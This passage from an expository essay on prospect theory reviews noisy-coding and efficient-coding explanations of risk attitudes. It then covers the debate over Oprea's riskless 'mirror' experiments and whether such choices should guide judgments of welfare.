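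Noise probably doesn't fully explain the effect of stakes. In an earlier study by Holt and Laury, people became more cautious as real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars. Khaw and colleagues accept that the ordinary diminishing utility of wealth may add to caution at that level. It could also have made Markowitz's acquaintances more cautious when they chose the sure million.

### Adapting to the amounts on offer

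The noise described so far doesn't depend on the amounts a person is used to. Neuroscientists have found, however, that the senses adapt. For example, someone who walks from a dark room into bright light can hardly see at first, because their eyes are still adjusted to the dark. According to the principle of efficient coding, the brain has limited capacity and uses most of it to distinguish the stimuli that occur most often.

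Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, apply this principle to gambles. In their model, a payoff X activates some of a fixed number of units, each with probability

θ(X) = sin²(½π·F(X)),

where F(X) is the share of payoffs in the person's environment that are smaller than X. Suppose a prize rises from $20 to $21. If prizes range evenly from $16 to $24, each unit's chance of being active rises from .50 to .69. If they range from $8 to $32, it rises only to .57, so the extra dollar is harder to notice.

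To test this, Frydman and Jin had 150 students choose between a sure sum and an even chance of a prize, with each of these ranges in turn. Of the hundreds of choices, 30 were the same in both conditions. In those 30, adding a dollar to the sure sum raised the share who chose it by 18.6 percentage points with the narrow range and 13.7 with the wide one. The students also had to say quickly whether a number was above or below a reference number, and they were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often. Noise in this task was only weakly correlated with noise in the risky choices (rank correlation .30).

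*Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), the published version of the study, reports another experiment, in which Frydman and Jin made large prizes more frequent. People then perceived the gamble's prize more accurately and took more risk, a change that a fixed value function can't explain.

Khaw and colleagues show how their model can include adaptation. If people use their limited capacity as well as possible, ν grows in proportion to σ. People then choose more randomly when the amounts vary more, as in Frydman and Jin's experiment, but the ratio of ν to σ stays the same, and so does β. In this version, a wider range of amounts makes people less consistent without making them more cautious.

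People do not seem to adapt perfectly to the values they encounter. In *Choosers Adapt Value Coding to the Environment, But Do Not Attain Efficiency*, Kurtz-David, Louie and colleagues (2023) studied divisive normalization, in which the brain's response to an option is its value divided by a total that includes the other values on offer or recently seen. In theory, this makes the best use of limited capacity when values follow a particular skewed distribution, but not when all values are equally common. The researchers gave 83 people in Sydney 320 choices between lotteries for each of these two distributions. A model with division described the choices better than one without it for both distributions, and the division was about equally strong in each.

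The participants did adapt in another way: the curvature of their responses changed between environments. But the direction of the change depended on which version of the formula the researchers used, and they pooled everyone's choices as if one person had made them. The study is evidence against the claim that people code amounts optimally, but not against the weaker claim that recent amounts affect how people see new ones. It also can't show that coding causes people's caution, because the researchers first estimated a risk-averse or risk-seeking utility curve for each participant and built the lotteries from it.

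### Decision by sampling

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a simpler explanation, decision by sampling, in 2006. In this theory, the value of a sum is the share of remembered sums that it exceeds, so people only need to be able to tell which of two amounts is larger. For example, a person might remember sums of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20, $50, $100 and $200. Going from $10 to $20 then adds as much value as going from $100 to $200, because each increase exceeds one more remembered sum. Sensitivity diminishes because this person remembers more small sums than large ones. Walasek and Stewart later applied the theory to loss aversion.

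Decision by sampling and efficient coding both depend on F(X), the share of amounts smaller than X. Both therefore predict that people respond more to an extra dollar when amounts vary little, as in Frydman and Jin's main experiment. Their predictions differ when large amounts become more common. In decision by sampling, a given prize then seems smaller because it exceeds fewer of the others. In a noisy-coding model, people expect larger prizes, which raises their estimate of the same prize.

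The evidence conflicts. Frydman and Jin's participants took more risk when large prizes were frequent, which fits noisy coding. In Walasek and Stewart's experiments, people were less willing to accept a given gamble when the other gambles offered larger gains, which fits decision by sampling. Neither theory in its simple form explains both results.

### Probabilities as blurred quantities

When the probability is known, the model above makes people cautious about all gains, likely or unlikely, so noise in how they perceive amounts of money can't alone produce the fourfold pattern. In lectures on *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, Woodford (2025) calls the pattern's variation in risk attitudes "even more puzzling" for expected utility theory than caution about small stakes.

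Khaw and colleagues' solution is to treat the probability as another quantity that people perceive with noise. People form an impression of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and combine it with the odds they usually encounter. If the noise and the spread of the prior are both small, the estimated probability is approximately

w(p) = αp^β / [(1 − p)^β + αp^β].

Here β again measures how much the person relies on the impression, and α depends on β and on the typical odds. Suppose β is .6 and the typical chance is 31%, which makes α about .72. The person then treats a 5% chance as 11%, an even chance as 42% and a 95% chance as 81%. Tversky and Kahneman's estimated weights for the same chances of gains are .13, .42 and .79. In this model, w(p) is an estimate of the probability itself, pulled towards the typical one, rather than a decision weight like theirs.

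The log odds are a plausible scale because people seem to distinguish probabilities better near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Khaw and colleagues cite Frydman and Jin's finding that people compare two fractions more accurately when both are small or both are close to 1 than when both are near one half. Similar biases appear when people estimate proportions with no gamble involved. Researchers dispute whether they also appear when people put a price on options without risk.

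If the curve comes from perception, it should change with the probabilities a person is used to. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that people's valuations of lotteries responded more strongly to differences between probabilities they had reason to expect often. Prospect theory with a fixed w cannot explain this change. A weighting function estimated in one experiment may therefore not apply in another that uses different odds.

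It is less clear which process produces the curve. The brain may encode probabilities as log odds, or it may devote most of its capacity to the most common probabilities. People may also avoid answers near the ends of a scale, which would raise estimates of small probabilities and lower estimates of large ones. A general model of noisy impressions and optimal decoding can include each of these processes, so a good fit to the inverse S shape doesn't show which of them produces it.

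### Losses and the zero point

The noisy-coding model treats losses as the mirror image of gains. Since large losses also seem smaller than they are, a person who wants to lose as little as possible on average will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. This gives a new explanation for the gift problems, in which people may care only about final wealth but form separate impressions of the gift, the sure amount and the possible gain or loss. The gift is part of both options and cancels out, which leaves a noisy comparison of two gains or two losses. Under this explanation, people's choices reverse because they process gains and losses separately, not because they want something other than final wealth.

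However, the model also predicts that if people perceive gains and losses in the same way, each person's chance of gambling on the gain and their chance of gambling on the loss add up to 100%. In 1979, 16% of participants gambled on the gain and 69% on the loss, a total of 85%. Among Millroth and colleagues' participants, the shares were 20% and 34%, a total of 54%. Different noise for losses could explain a total other than 100%, but it can't explain the 34%, because the gamble was fair and the model implies that at least half of people should take it. The least numerate participants were also the most likely to choose the safe option both times. If they have the noisiest sense of number, they should have been especially willing to gamble on losses.

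The basic model explains loss aversion even less well. Consider an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Because the probabilities are equal, a person in the model accepts whenever the gain seems larger than the loss. With a ν of .20, this happens 63% of the time, and more often with less noise. In the Rotterdam experiment, where students could win €11 or lose €10, only 12% accepted. The model can therefore explain caution about small gambles when people can only win, but not the refusal of Rabin's original bet.

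Khaw and colleagues point out that people may have different expectations for gains and losses. If they expect losses to be larger, the prior pulls their estimates of losses up. With equal noise and spread for both, the ratio of gain to loss at which a person is indifferent to an even bet is

G/L = (typical loss/typical gain)^((1 − β)/β).

With a β of .75, a person who needs a possible gain of $200 to risk losing $100 would have to expect losses eight times as large as gains. Khaw and colleagues leave open whether such expectations are realistic. Decision by sampling is the basis for another possible explanation. If small losses are more common than small gains in a person's memory, a loss of $20 will seem larger than a gain of $20 because it exceeds a larger share of the remembered losses than the gain does of the remembered gains. This explanation also depends on an assumption about people,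 in this case about what they actually remember.

These models also don't explain where the zero point lies when nobody states it. In the gift problems, the experimenters chose which sums to present as gains and losses, and the noisy-coding model takes those sums as given. It doesn't explain why a marathon runner would treat four hours as the point that separates success from failure.

### Perceived amount or felt value?

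The influence of recent amounts doesn't prove that perception causes the curve, because feelings about money also depend on comparisons. *The (Relative and Absolute) Subjective Value of Money* argues that people have no single scale for money and judge each sum against standards that come to mind at the time, so their pleasure or displeasure responds only weakly to the absolute size of a gain or loss. Someone could perceive $1,100 and $1,200 perfectly and still feel little difference between them.

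A better test would change how precisely people perceive the sums without changing what the money can buy. If the curve is a perceptual error, more time, fewer distractions or a clearer display should make choices both more consistent and closer to expected value. If people really value each further dollar less, the same help should make their choices more consistent but no less cautious. Some experiments instead ask people to remember letters or numbers, which is meant to make perception less precise, but their results differ on how much this affects caution.

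Choices that people can easily calculate are another test, because noise should have little effect on them. In Problem 11, 84% of respondents preferred a sure 500 to an even chance of 1,000, which is also worth 500 on average. Someone who knew this and cared only about the average would have had no reason to prefer either option. Khaw and colleagues chose awkward sums and a 58% chance because they expected students to calculate with simpler numbers. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of people's caution would remain if they knew exactly what each gamble was worth.

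## Are these choices preferences or mistakes?

For the median student in the 1992 experiment, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, although the expected loss was $5. The student may have disliked the risk enough to pay an extra $3 to avoid it, or may have misjudged the risk and would have settled on a lower sum after more thought. Prospect theory predicts the choice in either case.

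Recent work on this problem involves three separate questions: whether people reliably make the choices that prospect theory describes, what causes those choices, and whether an adviser or a government should treat them as a guide to what is good for the people who make them. People can reliably make the same mistake, so answering the first question doesn't settle the third.

### Lotteries without risk

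In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) took the risk out of gambles and kept everything else as similar as possible. Participants read a description of what was in 100 boxes. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box, opened at random. In the other, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes contain $25 and ten contain nothing, the lottery is a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50. Because a mirror's payment is certain, it has only one correct value. Someone who values this one at $19 would take $20 over $22.50, even though both amounts are certain.

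In ten of the twelve tasks, between 10% and 90% of the boxes contained a gain or loss of $25 and the rest contained nothing. Participants went down a list of sure amounts in steps of $1 and marked where they would switch from the boxes to the sure amount. In the other two tasks, which measured loss aversion, half the boxes contained a loss of $10 or $15 and the other half contained a gain. Participants chose between the boxes and nothing as the gain rose. If someone refuses to risk losing $10 until the gain reaches $16, that suggests a λ of 1.6. If they use the same cutoff with the mirror, they refuse a gain of $14 even though the mirror would then pay (14 − 10)/2 = $2 for certain.

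The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued a set of lotteries and a set of mirrors, in random order, without knowing at first that there would be a second set. They all received $6, and one in five also received the result of a randomly chosen decision. Their average valuations showed the whole fourfold pattern for both lotteries and mirrors, even though mirrors involve no probabilities. They also appeared loss averse about mirrors that would have paid them a sure gain.

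| Version of the experiment | Participants | Fourfold pattern in mirrors, relative to lotteries | Loss aversion in mirrors, relative to lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 184 | 97% | 80% |
| Earlier run, with an error in the instructions | 186 | 97% | 64% |
| Participants named a price instead of using a list | 100 | 99% | 83% |
| Students, with more training and higher pay | 113 | 82% | 54% |

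People who deviated more from expected value with mirrors also tended to deviate more with lotteries. In the main version, the correlation was .62 for deviations in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors, and only 14% as showing it in lotteries alone.

Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Another 90 people saw four boxes instead of 100, sometimes with $20 in place of $25, and gave much the same answers. The pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly, gave different answers to a repeated question or doubted their choices. Oprea suggests that many people avoid the effort of a careful valuation and settle for a rough one. Having people name a price rather than use a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. He concludes that such valuations are a poor guide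 to people's real tastes for risk, and that policymakers should not rely on the pattern when judging what people want.

### Did participants understand the boxes?

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a sample lottery and four about its mirror, and three quarters of them got at least one wrong. As another sign of confusion, Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

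Among the quarter of participants who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at or near their expected value and lotteries largely as prospect theory predicts. But these participants were not perfectly careful, since about 12% of them valued a worse prospect above a better one, a higher share than in any of the earlier studies.

Oprea replied that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and errors about mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, he added that people who made more errors deviated further from expected value in both lotteries and mirrors. If they had only mistaken the mirrors for lotteries, their valuations of real lotteries should not have been unusual. This is a good argument against that confusion, but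 many participants may still have been careless throughout.

### How random answers imitate the theory

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern without any help from prospect theory. Consider a 10% chance of $25, which has an expected value of $2.50. Valuations have to lie between $0 and $25. If people choose randomly from this range, their answers average $12.50, and nine out of ten are too high. Suppose one person in five answers this way and everyone else gives the expected value. The average valuation is then

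.8 × $2.50 + .2 × $12.50 = $4.50.

The same calculation for the other three parts of the pattern gives:

| Prospect | Expected value | Average valuation | Apparent attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | Seeking |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | Averse |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$4.50 | Averse |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.50 | Seeking |

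Nobody in this example distorts a probability. But an analyst who assumed a straight value function would divide $4.50 by $25 and conclude that a 10% chance has a decision weight of .18, which is close to the 1992 estimate of .19.

Random answers affect the median much less than the mean, which is why the two sides argued about which average to use. In the example, the median valuation of the 10% chance stays at $2.50 until more than 55% of people answer at random. Oprea showed that the *mean* valuations of mirrors followed the fourfold pattern even among people who had made no errors on the questions, and that these people's valuations of mirrors and lotteries were strongly correlated. For both lotteries and mirrors, about three quarters of deviations from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts. In his second *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea objects that the median hides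 this imbalance.

Simonsohn (2025) defended using the median in *"Complexity" 2*. When he repeatedly resampled the data, most of the medians for mirrors never changed. He also found that only 3% of people valued the mirror of the 10% chance at close to the mean.

Both descriptions of the data are correct. The typical person who understood the questions priced mirrors correctly, while others erred mostly in one direction. This imbalance doesn't require a special way of thinking about lotteries, because random answers to the eight tasks that measure the fourfold pattern would deviate in the direction of prospect theory about 82% of the time.

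Random answering could also produce the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, because a careless person is likely to be careless about both. Oprea accepts this and counts noisy and inattentive answers among the shortcuts that mirrors should detect. He suspects that the dispute is partly about words. The remaining disagreement is about whether earlier evidence for prospect theory contains as many of these answers. Other studies found a much lower rate of incoherent valuations, which suggests that it doesn't. Nearly all the students in the 1992 experiment also showed the whole pattern, which a few careless participants could not have produced.

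### Choosing instead of pricing

Simple choices are a better test of the theory, because random answers weaken the pattern it predicts. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, those who answer at random split evenly and move the result towards 50%. The 1979 problems had this form, so careless answers can't explain the large majorities in Problems 3 and 3′.

In "There is No Smoke with Mirrors when Instructions are Clear" (2025), George Wu used simple choices to compare lotteries with mirrors. According to Data Colada, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The lottery result was weaker than the theory implies, since only about half the participants took a 10% chance of a gain.

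However, Ferdinand Vieider found that simple choices about mirrors were almost identical to choices about lotteries. Oprea adds that few of Vieider's participants made incoherent choices, so widespread confusion is less likely to explain his results.

### Doubt about one's own answer

People may also give cautious, middling answers on purpose because they don't know what a lottery is worth to them. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber develop this idea in "Cognitive Uncertainty" (2023), their term for people's doubt about whether their own decision is the best one for them. In their account, people with such doubts move their answer towards a default and therefore react too little to the odds.

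Suppose everyone takes $12.50 as the default for a $25 prize and averages it with their own calculation, giving the default a weight of one fifth and the calculation four fifths. They will all value a 10% chance at $4.50 and a 90% chance at $20.50. These averages are the same as in the example with random answers, but now the median changes too. The default has an effect similar to the pull towards typical amounts in Khaw and colleagues' model of noisy perception.

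Enke and Graeber asked people about their doubts and made some problems more complex. According to Oprea's summary of their results, this kind of insensitivity accounts for much of what researchers call probability weighting, and for errors in how people form expectations and revise their beliefs. In Oprea's experiment, people with more doubts showed more of the fourfold pattern and more loss aversion, in both mirrors and lotteries.

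People can doubt a choice without having made a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) had 600 people make choices with and without risk and explain why they were less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which can be true of even an excellent decision. People mainly gave reasons that implied a possible mistake, such as misunderstanding the options or relying on a shortcut, for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of choices without risk.

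In the researchers' main experiment, people were also more confident when they played safe. They took the sure amount 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 on a scale of 100, and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence indicated a mistake, the mistake would be gambling rather than caution. Bernheim and colleagues don't deny that doubt can make people less sensitive to the odds, but in the risky choices they studied, less confident people responded more strongly to changes in the options.

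### Telling people that there is no risk

The same researchers examined why people make similar choices with and without risk. Their 999 participants chose between a sure amount and a bag of tickets. In a risky task, half the tickets might pay $30 and the rest nothing. In the corresponding task without risk, every ticket paid the same sum, but participants had to calculate it from a formula such as 50% of $30. The sure amount was $1 more than the bag's average in about half the tasks and $1 less in the others, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount about half the time.

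At first the results resembled Oprea's. People took the sure amount in 76% of the risky tasks and in 64% of the tasks without risk. When the researchers reduced the chances of both options to a fifth, the share who took the safer option fell by 17 percentage points in the risky tasks and by 14 points in the tasks without risk. The 1979 respondents also became less cautious when both chances shrank.

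Other participants had to write down what each ticket would pay before they chose. They made the wrong choice in 11% of the tasks without risk, compared with 24% for the first group, and much of the similarity disappeared. With real risk, they were as cautious as the first group and took the sure amount 74% of the time. This caution did not come from misreading the tickets, because people took the sure amount more often when they had described the tickets correctly (75%) than when they had not (67%). The similarity also weakened when the researchers separated the two types of task and showed a red notice saying that a task involved no risk.

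Some errors remained even when people had described the tickets correctly. When one option was a plain amount and the other required a calculation, 68% of these errors favoured the plain amount. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people may not trust their own arithmetic. If so, a formula with a certain result feels like a gamble, and avoiding it is a kind of risk aversion. The similarity between the two types of task would then not show that caution about real lotteries is a mistake.

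These results, along with Wu's, make it likely that much of the similarity in Oprea's data came from people who overlooked the absence of risk or paid little attention. They don't rule out his explanation entirely, because the formulas may have made it too obvious that a calculation was needed, which would have made the tasks easier than real lotteries. An experiment of this kind has to be clear enough that people notice there is no risk, but hard enough that they are tempted to use the same shortcuts they use for lotteries, and there is no agreed way to achieve both. Bernheim and colleagues' tasks also contained no losses, so their results can't be used to explain why people appeared loss averse about mirrors.

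### Would the same pattern without risk refute prospect theory?

*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) argues that Oprea's experiment supports prospect theory, though many readers took it as evidence against the theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the value function on general principles of perception, which they expected to apply well beyond gambling. If the value function reflects a general feature of perception and judgment, we would expect people to respond too weakly to differences between mirrors as well.

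Wakker attributes part of the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people choose, wisely or not. Oprea explains in a footnote that he uses it only for the ranking that reflects a person's true interests. When he writes that people's behaviour comes from mistakes and not from true risk preferences, a reader who assumes the usual definition will think he has refuted prospect theory. Under his own definition, he is saying that the choices are not fully rational, which Kahneman and Tversky had already said in 1979. They wrote that valuing changes instead of final states, and using decision weights that differ from probabilities, must have "normatively unacceptable" consequences.

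In his first *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea agrees that the patterns are real. He distinguishes two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory. It may describe people's considered tastes for risk, or it may describe the shortcuts they use because it is hard to work out what a lottery is worth to them. He sees his experiment as support for the second.

Both interpretations use the same equations but can lead to different predictions. If the weights come from shortcuts, they should change with the layout of the question and the effort people make, whereas a stable taste for risk should not depend on the answer format. Oprea found that the weights changed when people named a price instead of using a list. Shortcuts therefore seem to explain part of what researchers measure in pricing tasks, even if results from mirrors overstate how much.

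### Should the pattern guide judgments of welfare?

Kahneman and Tversky meant prospect theory to describe how people choose, not to advise them. They thought people would normally correct an inconsistent choice once they noticed that it violated a rule they wanted to follow. Two later studies cited by Oprea support this view. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) and Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball (2023) found that people endorsed the axioms of expected utility theory but often failed to follow them when choosing between lotteries.

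Oprea concludes that welfare analysis should not accommodate the pattern. Wakker agrees that it is irrational but thinks the theory is still useful for welfare analysis, because an analyst can use it to correct people's choices. In 2001, he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto proposed a method in which the analyst estimates a person's decision weights and loss aversion, removes their effects and bases advice on what remains.

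Under the 1992 estimates, for example, an even chance of winning $100 is worth about $37 to a person, who will therefore prefer a sure $40. If an analyst replaces the decision weight of .42 with the true probability of .50 but keeps the curvature of the value function, the gamble is worth about $45, and the analyst would advise the person to turn down the $40. If the curvature is also a perceptual error, the corrected value is $50.

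The advice thus depends on which parts of the theory the analyst treats as errors, which can't be determined from people's choices alone. Loss aversion is the hardest part to classify. Someone who feels a loss more intensely than an equal gain is worse off after losing, so giving losses extra weight may be reasonable. In Oprea's student sample, apparent loss aversion was about half as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. He acknowledges that a real dislike of losses could explain the difference, although lotteries may also be harder to value than mirrors.

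Bernheim and colleagues set a higher standard, under which an analyst should disregard a person's choice only with reliable evidence that the person could have chosen better by their own standards. Neither low confidence nor similar errors in tasks without risk currently provides that evidence. But a lack of evidence doesn't prove that the choice was good. The researchers' check of whether people understood what each ticket paid missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices in the tasks without risk. The researchers also don't call every choice that could be improved a mistake, because a person may sensibly use a shortcut to save effort even when an adviser who has already done the calculation could help them choose better.

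Oprea notes that there is little evidence that telling people a lottery's average payoff changes how they value it. If they only had trouble calculating that average, the information should help a great deal. He suggests that people still find it hard to decide how much the risk matters to them. They may also just dislike the risk.
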